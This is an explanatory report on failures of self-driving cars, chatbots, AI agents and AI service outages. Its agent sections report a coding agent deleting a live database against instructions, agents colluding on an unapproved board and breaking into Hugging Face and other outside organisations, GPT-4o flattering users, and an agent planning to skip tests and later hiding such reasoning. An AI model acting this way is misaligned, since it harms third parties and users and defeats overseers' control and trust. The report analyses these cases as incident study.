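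### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but still ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

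Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with the engineering firm Exponent handling the technical side, and published their findings in January 2024. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as an impact to the side of the car, so the car started to pull over, as it was programmed to do. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but in this one it caused a second set of injuries. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit someone and would not have driven on without checking.

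Investigators depend on companies for evidence, and after the crash Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At those meetings, staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some of them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm paid by Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding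 the taxi business a month later.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. At least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it seemed able to do. Bainbridge would have predicted this. The investigation did not establish how often Autopilot drivers crash compared with other drivers.

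Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for an update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers. By April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 further crashes in cars that had received the update, and it opened a second investigation, into whether the update was adequate. It noted that drivers could easily reverse part of the update.

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, also requires a human supervisor in customers' cars. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars equipped with it, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The agency was examining 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing into lanes of oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered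 a junction on red and hit another vehicle. This was a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk. NHTSA had opened an earlier investigation in October 2024 into four crashes in poor visibility.

Nobody in Tesla's driverless taxis has to supervise the driving. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). The petition involved about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla claims on its website that the taxis have caused no injuries, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

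### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo is the best test of whether repairs last, because it runs the country's largest driverless service and has had to repair the same kinds of behaviour more than once. It also owns its cars, so it can update all of them without waiting for customers.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children might have been crossing. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long included a feature to stop cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, so a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes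 calculate that it was in the way and move off. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, much as Knight Capital's retired trading program did nothing until someone reused its setting.

The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car with no human supervisor inside passed a bus that was letting students off. NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other cases already, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, after its safety board had considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

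The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. By late January 2026 the count had reached 23. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall.

One of the later cases, on 12 January, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the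 extended stop arms. There was no crash. The November update had stopped cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way, but it could not have prevented a remote assistant's wrong answer. Waymo might therefore have fixed the original fault and still had cars passing school buses.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether a recall remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

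Most incidents came after the repair, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. If 60 per cent of the incidents came in the later period (an invented figure), the number per month would still have fallen by about three-quarters. The incidents show that the repair did not end the behaviour, but it may still have reduced it. Waymo's figure is also imperfect evidence, because it depends on citations, which require someone to report the violation and police to act on it, and because schools close for the summer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin cases.

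### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones around Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. The incursions near San Francisco, in which seven cars drove between cones, happened on 18 May.

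Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in one of the cars. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Slade told a local television station the car accelerated to about 70 mph along the closed lane. "No one was picking up," he said. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area. The speed is Slade's estimate, but Waymo confirmed in its filing that its cars could drive "at speed" in construction zones.

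Waymo took its cars off the freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It told NHTSA that its new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every affected vehicle by 29 June.

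The cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Waymo's later filing. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back all the traffic behind them. Waymo restricted where its cars could go that day, but they entered closed lanes three more times on 9 November.

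On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and earlier repairs (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that its service on ordinary streets was still operating safely, with more than half a million trips a week. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

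Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes. The recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The only remedy so far has been to keep the cars off freeways. A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

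Whether the June repair failed depends partly on how one describes the fault. Waymo attributes the November recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane, and patrol cars had closed some of those lanes where there was no construction. The DMV saw recurring incursions into construction zones. Both descriptions fit, and Waymo may well have fixed the particular errors its engineers found in May. It had also expanded freeway service to Austin in September, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars handled correctly, so the rate of incursions could have fallen.

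Waymo changed its operations or software in April, June and early November, and each time its cars entered closed lanes again. The first two times, it had judged the cars ready to return to full freeway service. Its tests before each return evidently did not include enough of the situations the cars later encountered. A failure rate alone could not have revealed this, because it would not show what the company believed when it sent the cars back.

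### Water, hand signals and a child in the road

Other Waymo cases show the same difficulty with judging what a situation requires. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road "may slow but not stop". It temporarily restricted driving in bad weather. But in May two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). By October the company said it had fixed the problem.

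Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May a car stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle, as AutoSpies described in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The software did not keep applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. This resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement, although the two companies' systems were otherwise very different. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

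The cars' sensors detected the bus, the water and the officer, but the software responded wrongly to each. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who thinks automated cars are safer than human drivers, made a similar point about the freeway ban in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He said that such a car can identify everything on the road, but "many times, it can't understand context". The construction zones only partly fit this pattern, because Waymo thinks its cars sometimes failed to recognise them.

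A collision in Santa Monica, California, is much less clearly a failure. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl near an elementary school. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Many careful human drivers might have hit her too, though a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. Both federal agencies are investigating.

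### When the backup is a person

Bainbridge's argument accounts well for the operator in Tempe and for many Autopilot drivers, who had to watch a machine that usually worked without their help. It explains the Austin incident less easily, because the remote assistant did not have to notice a problem unprompted or take over a moving car. The car was stationary, and its query specified exactly what to check. Investigators have not established whether the assistant had a poor view of the bus, was in a hurry or simply made a mistake.

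Remote assistance also has a structural weakness because it helps most when the car's software detects a problem and requests help. A failure to recognise a closed lane triggers no request, so the same fault can cause the software's error and keep the remote assistant from catching it. Hiring more assistants would not fix this common-cause failure. Waymo would need staff who could spot trouble without a request, or information about closures from a source other than the car's own perception. Its June repair included some of each.

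Remote staff can be useful after an accident. In Santa Monica, a remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. In San Francisco, Cruise's car pulled over on its own before anyone had checked what was underneath it.

### How cases come to be investigated

Investigators choose cases because someone died, a regulator received complaints or a video spread online, so their files are a poor guide to how automated cars usually behave. In the school bus cases, for example, Austin's buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the stop arm, and the district collected the recordings. If Waymo's cars were equally bad at some other manoeuvre that no camera records, there might be no investigation. The files also don't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall, as Waymo says.

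The same selection affects the evidence about repairs. Regulators have no reason to open a second inquiry when a software update stops the behaviour, but a failed update may lead to a recall query, a ban and extensive news coverage. Waymo has presumably corrected many faults that nobody heard of again, so its record in these cases will look worse than its record over all repairs. The cases still show that Waymo's tests can miss serious faults, but they do not show what share of its repairs fail.

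Investigators also scrutinize self-driving cars far more closely than human drivers who do the same thing. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. People were driving five of them, and the NTSB is investigating the sixth, which was driving itself. The extra scrutiny is reasonable because a careless driver endangers people on one road at a time, whereas Waymo's faulty software release of August 2025 went into more than 3,000 cars.

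## Chatbots and AI agents that gave wrong answers or took wrong actions

No agency investigates chatbot and AI agent failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The public usually learns about a failure from the company that runs the system or from the person it harmed, and both have an interest in how the failure is described. Ezell and colleagues point out that public accounts of agent failures tend to lack the records an investigator would most want, such as the agent's written reasoning, because these can be sensitive. The causes are therefore less certain than in the Tempe crash, even when nobody doubts the harm.

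### A refund rule that did not exist

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that said the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

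Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

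The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

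The evidence doesn't establish that Air Canada's chatbot "hallucinated", as commentators often say, meaning that a language model produced a plausible statement with no basis. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many customer-service chatbots of that time selected from answers that staff had written. If an employee had typed the wrong rule, or forgotten to delete an old one, the result would have looked the same to Moffatt. The decision is therefore weak evidence about language models, though it is useful on who has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes.

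Human instructions can also make a language model go wrong. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions for every conversation, so one bad edit can affect all conversations.

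### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

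The fault came from training on the wrong signal. In one stage of training, a model answers many prompts, and each answer receives a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

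An example with invented numbers shows how training on user ratings can make a chatbot flatter people. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 with users. If user ratings count for a tenth of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training will favour flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it.

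OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics and coding as well as the model's personality, generally gave good results, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while sycophancy put people with no bad intentions at risk.

The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and their reactions are compared with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But this test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on that same approval. An error in what users reward would distort both the training and the test, much as one mistaken document can defeat several of Reason's checks.

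Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. In the accidents that Leveson studied, warnings often failed to reach the people in charge. This warning did reach them, but it was vague, and they gave more weight to favourable figures.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had found the fault in about two days, but only after the update had gone out to users generally.

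OpenAI is the only source for most of these details, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it reported no experiment separating their effects. But a company has little reason to claim falsely that it overruled its own testers. OpenAI promised to treat a model's bad behaviour as a reason to block a release in future, even when the measurements look good.

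### Deaths after long conversations

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. The two sides dispute what ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, and a court has to decide that on evidence the public has mostly not seen.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company told the court that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice on self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, and that his parents had quoted selectively from the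 conversations. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The logs OpenAI filed are under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether either side quoted them fairly.

Lawyers filed seven more suits that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which supports a small part of this allegation. That does not show what anyone knew when the model came out in May 2024, and the withdrawal of one update after a few days does not show how the model behaved in conversations that lasted months.

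Some suits concern violence against other people. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In another suit, a North Carolina man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. The alleged poisoning plot is itself unproven, since prosecutors dropped the charges against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

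Even if all the allegations are true, excessive agreement would not explain every case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the lawyers are right, the chatbot introduced the harmful idea, whereas both sides in the Raine case agree that Adam brought up suicidal thoughts himself.

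In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. She died in February. Her parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented this because its public rules for its models already contained limits that users cannot override. The ban on reproducing copyrighted text is one such limit, but the guidance on medical advice has less force. An OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died.

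Judges have so far ruled mainly on procedure, and the two rulings described here did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the alleged harm. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought 13 suits together so that the parties could share evidence and argue common legal questions once, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the number at 12. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let Soelberg's estate pursue its own suit alongside the one over his mother's death, because whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

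The litigation was still growing at the end of the year. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated suits that echo earlier claims against Meta over social media (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the San Francisco proceeding included 33 suits, according to the local outlet Focal News (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

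Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. If it does, the families could hold its maker liable for harm caused by a defect without showing that the maker was careless. Tech Justice Law reads an earlier ruling against another chatbot company, Character.AI, as treating its language model as a product. OpenAI argued the opposite in October 2026, when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

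We can learn almost nothing about how dangerous ChatGPT is from the number of suits. OpenAI says that over 300 million people ask it about health and wellness every week. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide in a year, a round figure close to the world average. That would be 30,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many of those people would have left distressing conversations behind. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1 per cent, there would be 300 more or fewer deaths a year, and 33 suits are compatible with either. The complete logs of a single case could be much more informative, because they would record whether the chatbot discouraged a suicidal person, went along with them or made suggestions of its own. If any of these suits comes to trial, the court will be better able to examine that than anyone has been so far.

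### Permission to delete a database

In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite its instructions. The main cause was excessive permissions. An instruction to leave a database alone is only more text for the model to process, and the model may misread it or give it too little weight. But if the agent's account has no right to delete anything, the database software will reject the command however the model interprets its instructions. Engineers have restricted the accounts of human staff in this way for decades. The reported instructions were clear, so the model failed too, but its failure would have done little damage if the agent had been unable to reach the live data.

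Ezell and colleagues describe a similar case from 2024, which the researcher Buck Shlegeris had posted online. An agent with remote access to a computer made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. Ezell and colleagues count excessive access as a separate cause, since an agent often has more tools than its task requires.

Neither failure was caused by an attacker. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 92 are failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. That proportion is high partly because harmless failures of this kind are unlikely to become public. Developers' tests can miss such failures. Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker triggers every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a routine job. OpenAI's safety evaluations had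 a similar gap in 2025, when they concentrated on malicious users.

In the same records, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the cases in which a person had to approve the agent's actions, and in 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that more autonomous agents do more harm. Only two records in the first group are attacks or spontaneous failures, against 33 in the second. The rest come from researchers who demonstrated or reported a weakness, usually without hurting anyone. The gap may therefore reflect how the cases became known rather than an effect of autonomy.

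### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, so this did not happen in ordinary use, but Hugging Face was a real company outside the test.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

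This case is unusual because outsiders investigated it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

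If METR is right, OpenAI's agents were pursuing a task far beyond its authorised scope. The Replit agent misused access it already had, so a restricted account would have protected the database. OpenAI's agents, however, entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Limits on permissions still help against agents like these, but somebody also has to watch them and be able to stop them quickly.

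On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had configured the tests wrongly. The earliest test was in April, at least three months before the public heard about it. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

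The seriousness of the fault depends on whether the models could tell that these organisations were real. Cybersecurity tests normally involve telling a model to attack something, so a model that mistook a real company for a practice target misunderstood the exercise, and a properly configured test would prevent the harm. If the model recognised that the company was real and carried on, the fault is more serious, and better configuration would not fix it. Anthropic's word "misconfigured" suggests the first explanation, but Anthropic made the configuration mistake and is also the source of the account.

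### What better models would and would not fix

Fabricated content is the fault most likely to become rarer. More capable models tend to know more, and a chatbot that reads the airline's policy page before it answers has less need to guess. Bainbridge's argument suggests that part of the gain will be lost, since people check a source less once it is usually right. Suppose that wrong answers fall from one in 20 to one in 200, while the share that users fail to catch rises from half to 95 per cent. Undetected errors would then fall from 2.5 per cent of answers to just under 0.5 per cent. That is a fivefold improvement, where the model alone improved tenfold. (These figures are invented.)

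Better models will not by themselves solve the problem of training on the wrong signal, because a more capable model is better at earning a high score, including in ways its developers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the written reasoning of one of OpenAI's agents showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. When researchers penalised models for reasoning about such tricks, the models could learn to hide the behaviour instead. A fault that appears only in an agent's work on a large program might take much longer to find than flattery, which millions of people could see in their own conversations.

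Whether an agent has excessive permissions depends more on people than on models, and companies can reduce the problem now by giving each agent only the access its task requires. They will probably be tempted to give more, because an agent that has worked for a year without an accident seems safe enough to trust with the live database, and restricting it takes time every day. Mistakes may then become rarer but more damaging.

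AI agents could well exceed their authorised scope more often as they improve, because doing so partly depends on skill. A weak agent that strays from its task will usually get stuck, but a strong one may get into another company's systems. Models may also become better at respecting limits as they improve, which would counteract this increase. Counting the breaches of 2026 can't show which effect is stronger without also counting the comparable tests in which agents stayed within scope.

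## Service outages and what happens when many systems stop at once

An outage does harm because people have made plans that assume the system will be working, not because the model does something wrong, such as inventing a refund rule or deleting a database. A student who wants help with an essay can usually wait an hour, but a shop that has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot has nobody to answer customers during that hour. As more people come to rely on a system, an outage of the same length can do more harm, even if the software hasn't changed.

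### What stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI's June 2025 outage began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June, and the company declared it over at 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours later. Alarms went off immediately. Engineers began reinstalling the affected servers at 2 a.m., but they had no automatic way to restart the rest until almost 7 a.m. The outage was less severe than its length suggests, because most requests still succeeded. ChatGPT's failure rate peaked at 35 per cent. Even if it had stayed that high throughout the worst six hours, the failures would have equalled about two hours of complete outage.

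OpenAI's explanations of other outages also involve routine changes and maintenance. *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a wrong routing rule that made most requests to one service fail for 13 minutes. In March 2026, according to OpenAI, a scheduler ran a large batch of queued jobs at once, which reduced capacity for half an hour. On 14 July a routing change sent too much traffic to too few servers, and OpenAI reversed it after about 40 minutes.

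A longer outage on 23 July began when network maintenance failed at a company that provides infrastructure to OpenAI. Service had started to recover when the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic disrupted it again. OpenAI says this second disruption ended almost seven hours after the outage began. Perrow had warned that safeguards could cause accidents in this way.

Most outages have no public explanation. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 8,189 reports of trouble at 30 AI and cloud providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Removing duplicates left 5,868 separate incidents. In 95 per cent of status reports, the companies gave no cause. When they did explain a disruption to an AI developer's services, they most often blamed another company's cloud (27 per cent), a new release or changed settings (20 per cent), or too much demand (19 per cent). Companies may find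 it easier to explain an outage that was somebody else's fault, so these percentages may not hold for the unexplained outages.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's more detailed internal records for *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. They compared hundreds of thousands of these incidents with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services, and classified a smaller set of serious ones by hand. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2 per cent of the serious AI incidents, wrong settings 24.5 per cent and bugs in the code 21.5 per cent. Customers' incorrect use and operators' mistakes caused the rest.

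The AI incidents took 72 per cent longer to bring under control than the others, at 1.12 units of time against 0.65. Microsoft's policy was to hide the actual figures, so outsiders cannot convert these units into hours. Engineers rarely had time to correct the code during an incident, and did so in only 7.6 per cent of serious cases. More often, they restored an earlier version or improvised.

Staff and customers, not automatic monitors, discovered 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent in other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the gap. Some AI faults are also hard for a monitor to detect. In 14.5 per cent of the serious incidents, the service returned answers without an error message, but the answers were poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. A worn-out processor, for example, can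 make a model produce gibberish. A monitor that counts failed requests will miss this, because no request has failed. Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, and by that standard a complete outage is better than a fault like this.

The Microsoft data are from one company and end in early 2024, so monitoring may have improved since then.

### Three services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all developed problems within about an hour and a half. Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

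SpaceXAI, the company that runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for disrupting Grok, and apologised to unnamed "compute partners", meaning companies that use its computers. One such company is Anthropic, which makes Claude and was paying 1.25 billion dollars a month for one data centre, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Anthropic attributed Claude's errors to an infrastructure problem but had not said whether it was the Memphis outage, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

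The timing suggests that these two outages had a shared cause. Claude's errors began at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's at about 6:30. Wu counts 303 disruptions to Anthropic's developer services that lasted between an hour and a day, or roughly one every 2.2 days. At that rate, the chance that one would begin within ten minutes of Grok's failure by coincidence is about 0.6 per cent. If the Memphis outage had a 50 per cent chance of disrupting Claude that quickly (an invented figure), the timing is about 80 times as likely with a shared cause as by coincidence. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because people calculated the odds only after noticing the coincidence. The rental agreement makes a shared cause plausible even without the timing.

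ChatGPT's trouble looks more like a separate event. It began at about 7:43, and OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed by 8:17, although further errors followed (Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026)). Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures in their clouds that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The extra traffic could have contributed to the later errors, but it isn't necessary to explain the routing error.

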